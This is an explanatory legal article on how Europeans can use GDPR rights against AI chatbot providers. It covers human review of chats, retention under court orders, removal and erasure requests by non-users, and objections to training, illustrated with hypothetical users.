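On 14 September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published by the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the chatbot's replies. The investigation was based on leaked internal documents and real users' prompts. One aim of the project was to make ChatGPT flatter its users less. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admitted that sensitive details can get through.

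Removing the username gives limited protection because reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. A contractor rating an answer about Marta's tax return could therefore learn about her migraines and her divorce. OpenAI strips personal details with a model called Privacy Filter, but acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when there is little context.

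OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, help users with problems, handle legal matters and improve its models. Opting out of training stops only the last of these uses.

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page. Constantin argues that this falls short of EU law, citing the CJEU's September 2025 judgment in EDPS v SRB. The Court held that a controller's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. The duty therefore applies even though a contractor may not know who Marta is.

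OpenAI can say in its defence that the help page is public and that its European privacy policy tells users it shares data with vendors. The policy's list of vendors includes hosting, payment and customer service companies but does not mention anyone who rates answers, so a user who read the whole policy would have little reason to expect Project Lily.

Copies of chats kept for human review can last much longer than the chats themselves. Google keeps them for up to three years for Gemini. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people review chats. It reviews chats from users who have turned training on, after removing account identifiers. Anthropic gives no specific period for keeping these copies, and the closest figure is its five-year limit for de-identified training data. OpenAI gives no period on its page about human access to chats.

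The GDPR requires a controller to tell people how long it will keep their data or, if that is not possible, how it will decide. OpenAI's policy lists general criteria, such as the purpose and sensitivity of the data. Marta could not tell from these whether a contractor's copy will last a month or ten years, but she can ask. Article 19 also requires OpenAI to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data of an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Telling a contractor that works under its instructions to delete a file should take little effort.

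### The New York Times order

For several months in 2025, a court order in a New York lawsuit stopped OpenAI from following its 30-day deletion policy. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to preserve chats that might support its case. In May, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output data that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted.

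The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also covered developers who used OpenAI's API, unless they had an agreement under which OpenAI stores nothing. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. OpenAI put the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It also asked the magistrate judge to reconsider the order and appealed to the district judge.

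At first, the order did not exempt people in Europe. If Marta had deleted a chat on 1 June 2025, it would have disappeared from her history that day, but OpenAI would have kept it past the usual deletion deadline of 1 July. OpenAI did not answer yes or no when asked whether the order violated the GDPR. It said it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the Times' demand did not match its privacy standards.

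OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In an update on 22 October, the company said it no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It was still storing a limited set of other users' data from April to September 2025, which the Times continued to demand. The update gave no date for deleting the European chats.

The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had to give the plaintiffs users' chats. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

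### What the GDPR makes of such an order

The GDPR treats keeping data differently from handing it over. Suppose Marta had sent OpenAI an erasure request in June 2025. The exception for legal obligations does not cover American court orders, so to keep her chats OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims. It would have had to show that the lawsuit made keeping them necessary.

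OpenAI would have found it awkward to argue that it needed the chats for its legal defence. It had told the American court that the demand for all its output was far too broad, and a chat about migraines has no obvious connection with a newspaper's copyright. Its best reply is that a court can punish a company for destroying evidence, so keeping the data was part of defending itself. But if the risk of punishment were enough, almost any foreign order could qualify for the legal claims exception, and the other exception's limit to EU law would mean very little. OpenAI's argument is also weakened because its duty to keep European chats ended while the Times was still pressing for other users' data, so the lawsuit could evidently continue without the European chats.

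Under Article 48 GDPR, a foreign order to transfer or disclose personal data can be enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The 2025 preservation order required OpenAI to store data, so the wording of Article 48 did not cover the order.

An order to give logs to the other side does require disclosure, but Article 48 still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds, including Article 49, which covers transfers necessary for legal claims. American courts do not regard European restrictions as a bar to ordering disclosure. In Aérospatiale (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts may order a foreign company to produce evidence without first using the treaty procedure for obtaining evidence abroad.

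If the 20 million logs include chats from Europe, the GDPR may or may not apply to them, depending on how well OpenAI de-identified them. The GDPR would not cover anonymous logs. If some logs still identify the people who wrote them, OpenAI would have to show that the lawsuit needed those particular chats.

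## Making a request without an account

Ilse has never used a chatbot, and Jonas pasted his CV into ChatGPT without logging in, so neither has a delete button. Ilse wants ChatGPT to stop giving her neighbours a story about her and the school board, and OpenAI can act on that knowing little more than her name and the story. Jonas wants OpenAI to delete one conversation, which is harder because he has to show which one is his.

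### OpenAI's removal request for non-users

Italy's regulator first required OpenAI to offer tools for non-users in 2023. The current tool is the "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses" option in the company's privacy portal. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can use it whether or not they have an account. A legally authorised representative, such as a relative with a power of attorney, can also file for someone else, though OpenAI may ask for proof of that authority.

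OpenAI asks for:

- the personal details that appear in answers, such as a name, email address or phone number
- links to the ChatGPT chats that contain them
- detailed reasons why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate
- proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID
- a contact email address

It is odd to ask someone who has never used ChatGPT for chat links. Ilse heard about the answers from a neighbour. To get a link, she would have to ask ChatGPT about herself, and because logged-out users cannot save conversations, she would probably have to create an account first. She would then be giving OpenAI an email address and prompts about her past in order to have less information about her in circulation. If she does this, she should turn off the training setting before typing anything.

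A link to the conversation helps OpenAI because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time, and the link shows the reviewer what it actually wrote and which web pages it cited. The CNIL accepts that a developer may ask people for the prompts they think show that a model has memorised their data. It also recommends that developers keep a set of test prompts and question the model themselves, using what the person has told them. Ilse's name, her town and the address of the newspaper article would be enough for that. A screenshot from the neighbour should work as well as a link.

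OpenAI promises only to keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers. It warns that the information will stay on other websites and in search engines. It makes no promise about training sets or weights, so someone who wants those changed too has to ask separately. The CNIL recommends that companies tell people whether they took a request to be about the training data or the model, so Ilse can ask OpenAI to say which in its reply.

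### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI names nine factors. None is decisive, and one strong factor can outweigh several that point the other way. Seven are familiar from the Google cases: the person's role in public life, the age of the information, its sensitivity, its accuracy, the public interest in it, its effect on the person, and, for alleged or proven offences, how the proceedings ended. The other two are whether the information comes from an official source, which does not make it permanently relevant in OpenAI's view, and whether it is about someone who was a child at the time, in which case it gets more protection.

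Most of these factors favour removal for Ilse, a retired private person with an old dispute. OpenAI's best argument for refusing is that a quarrel between a teacher and a school board can show something about how a school was run. OpenAI also gives weight to information that helps people judge someone's professional conduct, which would count for more if she were still teaching. A request from a practising dentist with a recent disciplinary ruling would probably fail, since OpenAI specifically mentions users who want to assess professional services.

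The list departs from the GDPR because OpenAI describes the decision as a balance between the individual's privacy and other interests, and asks the individual for "precise reasons". Article 21 puts the burden on OpenAI once Ilse has described her situation, so she should win if the interests on both sides are equally strong.

The other departure concerns false statements. OpenAI treats accuracy as one factor among nine, and says that clearly incorrect information "may weigh in favour of removal". The right to correction in Article 16 involves no such weighing. Under its European privacy policy, OpenAI also considers the law and "the technical capabilities of our models" when handling requests to correct or remove inaccurate answers. Technical limits can affect which remedy is reasonable, but Article 16 contains no exception for systems that a company cannot correct.

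OpenAI also says that it cannot investigate disputed facts and relies on the evidence it receives. Ilse should therefore attach any evidence she has, such as the letter confirming her retirement if ChatGPT's output states that the board dismissed her.

OpenAI may grant the request, ask for more information or refuse. An earlier version of the form carried a notice that incomplete forms might not be processed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*. An incomplete form would be a poor reason to refuse, because the GDPR does not require a form.

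### Channels, costs and identity checks

A request needs no particular format, and a company cannot insist on its own form. When the EDPB consulted on its guidelines on access requests in 2022, Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on the right of access* noted that requests could arrive through many channels. Article 12, which governs how companies handle access requests, also covers erasure and objection requests. Ilse can email OpenAI at dsar@openai.com, the address in its European policy, instead of using the portal.

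The draft made an exception for requests sent to "completely random, or apparently incorrect, addresses", but a company's own customer inbox is neither. In Italy, the Garante fined a company called Barbuti €5,000 because it did not answer a deletion request sent to its e-commerce inbox in June 2024 and kept sending the person promotional texts (Rijo, 2026, *Italy's Garante fines Barbuti €5,000 for texts sent after erasure request*). Even so, Ilse would be wise to use the address that the company publishes for such requests and to keep a dated copy.

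Requests are free. A company may charge a reasonable fee or refuse only if it can prove that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, for example because the same person repeats it every week.

Identity checks make requests harder. Article 12(6) of the GDPR lets a company ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. For training data, the CNIL likewise says a company may ask for documents only if it reasonably doubts that the data belongs to the person. OpenAI, however, says it will require a government-issued ID or other proof from everyone.

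OpenAI can fairly reply that a non-user's identity is nearly always in doubt, because it has no login or billing record to compare, only an email from someone claiming to be a retired teacher in Ghent. An impostor could use an access request to obtain someone's private data, or a removal request to hide true information about a business rival's customers or an election candidate. Some check is therefore reasonable, but a passport may not be the right one. The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) treat copies of identity documents as inappropriate unless they are strictly necessary and national law allows them, because the copies are themselves a security risk. Ilse could offer weaker evidence first, such as an email from an address that the newspaper or her former school can connect with her. If she does send her ID card, she can cover the card number and anything else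 OpenAI does not need to match her name.

*Feedbacks on Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (Lauradoux and Santos, 2022) cites research showing that many organisations use weak methods to check identity, and that data protection authorities give differing advice and sometimes ask for documents they do not need.

### Deadlines

If OpenAI receives Ilse's email on Monday 2 March 2026, it has to answer by Thursday 2 April. If the request is complex, OpenAI can take two more months, until 2 June, but it has to tell her so and explain why by 2 April. If OpenAI refuses, it also has to give her its reasons by 2 April.

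Under the EU's general rules on time limits, a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. The deadline for a request received on 4 March 2026 would be 4 April, the Saturday before Easter, so OpenAI Ireland would have until Tuesday 7 April.

The EDPB's guidelines allow a company to pause its deadline for responding while it waits for proof of identity, provided it asked promptly. If OpenAI asked Ilse for proof on 9 March and she sent it on 16 March, the deadline would move by a week, to 9 April. If OpenAI first asked on 1 April, it would not have asked promptly.

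The CNIL gives retraining as an example of work that could justify the longer period, and suggests using filters in the meantime. OpenAI can't easily rely on that example for a removal request like Ilse's, because someone can read her email, look at the article and decide without a new training run.

### What a Milan court found wrong with Google's procedure

A company can reply to a request on time and still handle it inadequately. In October 2026 a court in Milan ruled on how Google handles delisting requests, in a case brought by members of the Italian digital rights association Algopolio against Google's American, Irish and Italian companies. According to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*, which cites the news agency Ansa, the court found that Google relied on automated replies that were too standardised to comply properly with Articles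 17 and 21.

The order requires Google to accept supporting documents and to give anyone it turns down reasons that refer to their own situation. *Diritto all’oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura* (D'Enrico, 2026) reported that Google would owe €20,000 for each day of delay if it missed the November deadline.

Google said it would appeal. Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) quotes its statement that dedicated teams examine each case meticulously and that its review is rigorous and fair. That may well be true, but the court's point would still hold, because a person who receives a stock refusal cannot tell whether anyone read the request and has nothing specific to challenge before a regulator. One of the claimants' lawyers described the ruling as requiring individual, non-automated procedures. That is the winning side's interpretation, and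 the reported order concerns documents and reasons, so a company could presumably still use software to sort requests.

The order binds only Google, and an appeal court may change it, but it applies the same articles that Ilse relies on against OpenAI. OpenAI's procedure looks better than the one the court criticised in one respect, since OpenAI invites supporting evidence. Whether it gives people adequate reasons depends on its replies. The Milan court objected to the sort of answer that says only "We have balanced your rights against the public interest". Someone could dispute a more specific reason, such as "The article describes how you spent public money as a councillor, and you are standing for re-election".

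### Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral

Google and Microsoft have accepted requests from Europeans to delist search results through web forms since 2014. A successful request may not change what their chatbots, Gemini and Copilot, write about Ilse, so she should name the chatbot in her request and include the answer it gave.

In 2023, Meta opened a form for people whose information it had obtained from third parties to train its AI. Artists who tried it that year complained that Meta would not process their requests without evidence that their personal information had appeared in its models' answers. OpenAI asks for similar evidence when a request concerns answers, but the artists' requests concerned training, and a model can learn from a person's data without ever repeating it in a form they could capture.

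Anthropic does not link training material to named people, so a request to it should include the addresses of the web pages concerned. Mistral is based in Paris, and its regulator is the CNIL, which has published recommendations on handling requests. xAI's chatbot Grok is available in its own app and inside the social network X, and a request should say which one produced the answer.

The GDPR requires all six companies to publish their contact details, and those of their data protection officer if they have to appoint one. An email to that address is a valid request even where the company would prefer a form. It should contain:

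- what the chatbot wrote, with the date, and a screenshot if there is one
- the web address of any page it cited
- the facts of the person's situation that make the answer harmful or out of date
- which rights the person is using (correction for a false statement, objection and erasure for a true one)
- whether the request covers answers only, or training data as well

### How companies answer in practice

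Evidence about how AI companies handle requests from non-users consists largely of individual complaints. The Decoder reported on one that noyb brought for a public figure after ChatGPT gave false information about them. OpenAI refused the person's request to correct or delete the information, saying in effect that it could block prompts containing the name but could not correct the one item. According to noyb, OpenAI also did not properly answer the person's request for access to their data. This happened before OpenAI introduced its removal form, and a single complaint cannot show how the company handles requests now.

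The EDPB's (2026) report on the right to erasure draws on the broadest survey, a questionnaire that national regulators sent to companies and public bodies of all kinds, 764 of which replied. The regulators found seven recurring problems. Some controllers had no proper internal procedure for requests, and some gave people too little information. Both problems had also come up in a similar exercise on access requests in 2024. Some controllers answered deletion requests by anonymising the data with techniques that did not work well.

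That last finding matters for chatbots because providers keep de-identified copies of chats after users delete the originals. But the controllers were describing their own practices to their regulators, so their accounts are probably more favorable than what a person sending a real request would experience. A better test would be to send the same request to each chatbot provider from people with different public profiles, then record how long the provider took to reply, what proof it demanded and whether the chatbot's answers changed.

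### Chats that no account ties to anyone

If Jonas, the student, closed the browser window after getting advice on his CV, he can no longer see the conversation, but OpenAI may still have it. The IP addresses and device identifiers that OpenAI collects might connect him to it, as might the cookies it says it uses to keep logged-out users' preferences from one visit to the next.

Messaging apps also link people to their chats. ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the EU in July 2026, and people can use it there without an OpenAI account (Pulcini, 2026, *ChatGPT di nuovo su WhatsApp in UE*). WhatsApp accounts depend on phone numbers, so someone who chatted that way may be easier to find than Jonas. Deleting the conversation on the phone would not delete OpenAI's copy.

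| What Jonas could send | Would it locate the chat? | Would it show that the chat is his? |
|---|---|---|
| The cookie from his browser | Yes, if OpenAI stored its value with the chat | Yes, unless others use the browser |
| IP address or device identifier, with the time | Possibly, in combination | Weakly; a student residence may share one IP address |
| Phone number, for a messaging app | Yes, if OpenAI stored it with the chat | Yes, if he can confirm a code sent to it |
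| A shared link, if one exists | Yes, exactly | No; anyone with the link can open it |
| The exact words he typed | Yes, if OpenAI can search the text | Fairly well, above all for his CV |

The cookie is the best evidence and the easiest to lose. Many people's first thought after pasting something private into a website is to clear their browser data, which deletes the cookie. Before clearing his, Jonas should save the cookie, write down the approximate time and copy any text he still has.

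Under Article 11 GDPR, a company doesn't have to keep or collect extra information just to identify people who might make requests later. If OpenAI can demonstrate that it cannot tell which chat is Jonas's, it must tell him so where possible, and the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply until he supplies additional information that identifies him. The CNIL adds that people can use any kind of information for this, including a pseudonym, and that the company may use that information only to deal with the request.

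OpenAI therefore cannot simply reply that Jonas had no account. It has to demonstrate that it cannot find his chat, which is harder because its own policy says it uses IP addresses and device identifiers to detect abuse. If these can connect a spammer's logged-out conversations, OpenAI would need to explain why they cannot connect Jonas's. It might have a good explanation, since flagging suspicious addresses requires less precision than finding one person's conversation, and OpenAI could delete another student's chat by mistake.

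Article 11's exemption does not cover Article 21, the right to object, so on a literal reading Jonas could still object to OpenAI using the chat for training even when the company cannot find it. This would help him little in practice. Under Article 12(2), a company can also decline to act on an objection if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person, and it could hardly remove a chat from a training set without knowing which one.

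Jonas may not have to prove his legal name either. Alston Privacy's *EDPB issues draft guidelines on data subject access rights* concluded from the EDPB's draft that an anonymous access request is not valid. For a logged-out user, though, what matters is whether the person making the request is the person who typed the chat. A matching cookie would show this even if OpenAI never learned his name, but a passport would not. A document with his name on it would help with a request about his CV, because the CV is information about Jonas no matter who pasted it.

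### A non-user in someone else's chat

Ilse's nephew has asked ChatGPT how to talk to her about her depression. The GDPR does not apply to him, because it exempts purely personal and household activities, but it does apply to OpenAI, so Ilse has to send any request to OpenAI.

She might never find out. Article 14 normally requires a company that obtains someone's data from another source to inform them, but it makes an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Providers would surely rely on that exception for people mentioned in chats. She could find out if her nephew told her, if he shared a link to the chat that ended up in search results, or if a security breach exposed the chat and OpenAI notified her.

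Ilse could also send OpenAI an access request for everything its users have written about her. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse, because it would have to search millions of people's private conversations for her name, and most of the results would be about other people. Under Article 15(4), the right to a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others. The clearest case for this limit is someone who has left a violent partner and asked a chatbot for advice about him. He must not be able to use an access request to read what they wrote.

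The right to erasure has no clause like Article 15(4), so the conflict has to be settled when assessing Ilse's objection. OpenAI has no contract with her and has to rely on legitimate interest. The strongest interest here is the nephew's, because he wants to keep a private conversation about his own family. An email provider would not delete a message from his inbox because it mentioned his aunt, and OpenAI would probably be entitled to leave the chat in place.

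Ilse's nephew needs the chat in his history, but his interest does not extend to OpenAI training a model on details of her depression or showing the passage to a contractor. If Ilse can point to the conversation, she has a much better case for having it removed from those uses, especially because it concerns her health. Her nephew controls the training setting, though, and the simplest solution is for him to turn it off and delete the chat.

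The balance would change if the user were a stalker using the chatbot to compile notes on her address and daily routine, because his interest in the conversation would deserve little protection and her interest in her safety would be very strong. She would still have to give OpenAI enough information to find the chat, such as a screenshot he had sent her or his account name. OpenAI could then delete the chat and tell her it had done so, without giving her a copy or disclosing anything else in the account.

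## Objecting to the use of one's data for training

Marta can use a setting to keep new chats out of ChatGPT's training. No setting covers the newspaper article about Ilse, so she has to object under Article 21 and explain why her situation calls for it. Even if she succeeds, the effect depends largely on when the provider receives her objection, because a company can leave an article out of a training set far more easily than it can remove the article's influence from a finished model.

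### Why providers rely on legitimate interest

A company that copies billions of web pages cannot ask everyone named on them for consent. It has no contact details for most of these people, and anyone who agreed could withdraw later. A contract would not justify the training either. Ilse has no contract with OpenAI, and Marta's covers only what OpenAI must do to provide the service. ChatGPT can answer her tax question without being trained on it. The other grounds in Article 6, such as a legal duty or a public task, rarely fit a commercial chatbot, which leaves legitimate interest.

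A provider could rely on consent to train on chats, since it can ask users on screen. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the GDPR does not rank one legal basis above another, so OpenAI may rely on legitimate interest even where it could have asked for consent. It must then respect the right to object and pass a three-step test.

### The three-step test

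The EDPB applied the test to AI models in a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator. A provider has to pass every step and document its reasoning. Regulators judge each case separately, so the EDPB has neither approved nor prohibited training on web pages in general.

The provider first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of such an interest, so most providers should pass this step. A company that trained on pirated books could still fail on lawfulness, since the EDPB mentions copyright among the laws that may matter here.

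The provider must next show that using personal data is necessary, meaning that it serves the provider's purpose and that no less intrusive method would work just as well. If the provider could build the chatbot without personal data, using that data is not necessary. The EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data involved.

A model could learn from the article about Ilse how Flemish newspapers write about schools without seeing her surname. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, which it considers especially suitable for language models. Providers can reply that software does not reliably distinguish a retired teacher from a minister, and that a chatbot with scrambled names would be useless for questions about politics or history. That is a good argument for keeping the names of public figures, but a weaker one for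 keeping the names of people in a local dispute.

OpenAI would find it harder to show that using Marta's chats is necessary, because it can contact her. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed members' details to sponsors, the CJEU observed that the association could have asked its members first. The EDPB refers to that judgment when it contrasts data from a company's own customers with data about strangers. OpenAI could answer that far fewer people would agree if asked, and that a smaller set of chats would not serve its purpose equally well.

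In the last step, the provider weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. The EDPB considers the kind and amount of data, whether it concerns children, and the possible consequences for people. Financial and location data can have a serious impact even though Article 9 does not cover them, so Marta's tax return counts heavily. Scraping carries additional risks because it is indiscriminate, and people who feel watched may censor themselves.

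People's reasonable expectations also matter. These depend partly on whether they published the information themselves, have any relationship with the company, and know that the information is online. All three factors favour Ilse, because a journalist wrote the article, she has never dealt with OpenAI, and she may not know that the newspaper put its archive on the web. A line about training in the privacy policy is not enough by itself to show that Marta expected her data to be used for it. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of personal data, the CJEU doubted that a company's wish to improve its product could override users' interests when it processed data on a large scale and they could not expect this.

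### Protective measures

If the balance seems to favour the people concerned, a provider can try to change it by adding safeguards. The EDPB's examples include:

- waiting for a reasonable period between collecting a training set and using it
- offering an opt-out from the start, with no need to give reasons
- erasing data on request even where no ground in Article 17 applies
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, and how to make it do so again
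- not collecting from sites that object to scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which contains instructions for crawlers
- keeping a list of people who do not want the company to collect data about them from particular sites
- telling people about the training through emails or media campaigns as well as a privacy notice

None of these is compulsory in every case. Measures that the law already requires, such as answering valid erasure requests on time, do not count as extra safeguards.

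Unlike an objection under Article 21, an opt-out under this list does not require Marta to give reasons or the provider to weigh them against its own. The opt-out may also be part of what makes training lawful. If a provider relies on one to pass the balancing test, and the form is hidden or does not work, its legal basis weakens for everyone's data, including the data of people who never tried to use the form.

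### Why timing matters

Suppose a provider collects web pages on 1 March, starts training on 1 June and releases the model in October.

| When Ilse objects | What the provider can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| February, before collection | Make its crawler skip the article | Copies of the article on other sites |
| April, after collection but before training | Delete the article from the collected text | Copies it has not found |
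| July, after training has started | Leave the article out of the next model and block answers about it | Whatever the current model has learned from it |

In February and April, she only needs to supply the article's web address. In July, the provider has to deal with the model itself, which is much harder. Her objection is still worth sending, because companies keep training new models and may reuse the same collected text each time.

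The provider usually has one month to reply, so if she objects on 15 May, it can reply as late as 15 June, two weeks after training began. She should therefore also ask for restriction under Article 18. The provider would then have to leave the article out on 1 June, even if it had not yet decided on her objection.

Ilse can only object in time if she knows about the collection. According to the EDPB, companies that scrape the web must inform people individually unless they fully meet the conditions of the exception in Article 14. In practice, someone who has never used a chatbot will probably learn about the training from the news, if at all. So the delay between collection and training helps people who follow the subject much more than it helps Ilse.

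### Meta and the Cologne ruling

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave Europeans an unusually clear chance to object before it trained AI on their public posts. It had planned to start using the posts in June 2024, but paused after the privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) intervened. The DPC then asked the EDPB for the opinion described above.

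In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training its AI on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with Meta AI, but not on private messages between friends and family. It notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. People without an account could object as well. Training began on 27 May, six weeks after the announcement. Italy's Garante warned that an objection made before the end of May would keep all of a person's information out of training, while a later one would cover only what they published afterwards.

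The DPC did not stop the training. In a statement on 21 May 2025 it listed changes that Meta had made at its request, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, filtering and de-identification of the training data, and output filters. It also required Meta to report in October on how well these safeguards were working.

On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request from a German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, for an urgent order against Meta. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and that no less intrusive method would work as well, because training needs large amounts of data that Meta could not reliably and completely anonymise.

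In balancing the interests, the court relied partly on the EDPB's opinion. Meta planned to use only data that search engines could also find. It had announced its plans in 2024 and informed users, who could object or set their posts to private. The training data would not contain direct identifiers such as users' names, email addresses or postal addresses. The court accepted that the data would include sensitive data and information about third parties and children, but did not think this outweighed Meta's interest given the safeguards. It also saw no breach of the Digital Markets Act, which restricts large platforms from combining personal data across their services, because Meta was not merging information about individual users.

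For sensitive data about other people, the court drew on GC and Others, the CJEU's case on search engines. It held that the ban in Article 9 takes effect when the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. Meta therefore did not have to find every mention of someone's illness before it started training. The ruling is convenient for providers, but Meta, unlike a search engine, had time to filter its data first.

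The court decided after only a summary examination, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and its ruling does not bind courts in other countries. The ruling also helps Meta more than it helps a company that scrapes newspapers, because Meta could notify most of the people concerned and offer them a form, and they could make their posts private. Ilse received no notice from OpenAI about the newspaper article, and she cannot make the newspaper's archive private.

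### LinkedIn

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, started training AI models on European members' data on 3 November 2025. It used profile details and public posts but not private messages. The setting that allowed this was on by default, as with ChatGPT's personal plans, so members who objected had to turn it off.

LinkedIn told members that opting out would stop future training but would not affect training already done. The Dutch regulator urged people to opt out before the start date and warned that LinkedIn wanted to use data going back to 2003. Someone who wrote a post as a student in 2008 could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on it, which counts in their favour under the balancing test. It counts in LinkedIn's favour that it could tell members about the change directly and give them an opt-out setting.

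### What an opt-out misses

The GDPR protects a person's data even when someone else posts it, but an opt-out usually covers only that person's own account. Meta warned that it might still use information about people who had objected, or who did not use its products, if they appeared in another user's photo or were mentioned in a post or caption. Ilse's nephew can opt his own posts out of Meta's training, but not a former pupil's post that mocks Ilse.

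The right to object is broader than these forms. Article 21 covers data about Ilse, whoever published it, so she can object to Meta's use of the pupil's post. She has to find the post, send the link and explain her situation. If the pupil writes a second post, a provider would have to recognise Ilse in it to apply her objection, and a common name makes that difficult.

An opt-out with one company also doesn't bind others. If Marta turns off training on LinkedIn, other companies may still have copied her public profile. She would have to object to each one separately, and she may not know who they are.

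### Private messages reached through AI agents

People can now connect AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to their email and messaging accounts. If Ilse's nephew connects an agent to his inbox to answer his mail, the agent can also read the emails Ilse has sent him. She has no account with the provider, so she has no setting to change.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reported in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several global technology companies had planned to train models on data extracted from private messages. After talks with the DPC, the companies gave clear commitments not to do so. The DPC said that such training seriously intrudes on the private space of users and non-users and is incompatible with the GDPR.

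This protects Ilse better than any opt-out could, because it does not depend on her knowing about the agent or on her nephew's settings. But the DPC did not name the companies, so she cannot check whether the agent's provider is among them. The commitments cover only training, so the agent can still read her emails to do its work. They are also promises to the regulator rather than a formal decision, although the DPC has said it will take further action where necessary.

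If her nephew pastes her email into a chatbot instead of connecting his inbox, the text becomes part of an ordinary chat, and his training setting applies. The DPC's reasoning could extend to this case, since pasting the email doesn't make it less private, but the DPC's statement is about data that companies obtain through agents and similar tools.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) also obtained commitments from several companies not to use special category data for training. While talks on this and other issues continue, the DPC has reminded people of their right to opt out of training.

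### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to state that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for training AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its changes to the GDPR are not yet law, although its postponement of deadlines in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, took effect in July 2026.

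The Commission's proposal included a new Article 88c, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, as ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. In return, companies would have to take protective measures, including giving people an "unconditional right to object". To object, Ilse would no longer have to describe her situation, and OpenAI could not refuse by citing compelling grounds of its own.

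The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, at first rejected Article 88c in a draft of 15 April 2026, Agence Europe (2026) reported. In *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (Council of the EU, 2026), a collection of governments' comments from March, Latvia objected that special rules for AI would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses.

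Governments were due to agree on a position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft contained the AI provision again, now as Article 88bis. The Council agreed on its position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

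Under the Council's version, companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many providers already do this, but that its legality was disputed. The balancing test would remain, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Protective measures and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis.

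Today, the right to object does not apply to data that a company processes under a contract, such as the prompts it needs to answer Marta's questions. According to Cornelißen, the Council would extend the right to such processing if it involved AI. But this would be the ordinary right, which requires the person to give reasons and allows the company to refuse, and the Commission's unconditional right would be dropped.

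### Sensitive data left in training sets

Both versions would also loosen the ban on using special category data. A provider could not deliberately collect such data for training, but it would not break the law merely because some remained in a huge training set. It would have to remove any it found or, where that was not feasible, make sure the data did not appear in answers or reach third parties.

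The Commission would allow this fallback when removal takes disproportionate effort, while Cornelißen describes the Council's version as applying when removal is technically impossible. Deleting an article from a stored text collection meets neither condition, so a provider would have to do it. Removing the article's influence from a trained model could easily meet both, so the fallback might become the normal outcome for finished models.

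If the article mentioned Ilse's depression, she can currently rely on ground (d), unlawful use. Under the proposals, OpenAI could reply that the information was there incidentally and that it had taken measures to avoid collecting it. OpenAI would then be treated as having found the data when it received her message, and would have to act from that point. The Cologne court had already accepted something similar for Meta.

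| | Law in December 2026 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for training | Possible after the three-step test | Confirmed in Article 88c | Confirmed in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Article 21, with reasons | Unconditional | Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
| Sensitive data left in training sets | Banned unless an exception in Article 9 applies | Remove; if disproportionate, keep out of answers | Remove; if not possible, keep out of answers |

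### Pseudonymised data and access requests

The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data, but the Council refused. Part of the idea survives in a new Article 25a on pseudonymised data. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people it describes. If that party passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again.

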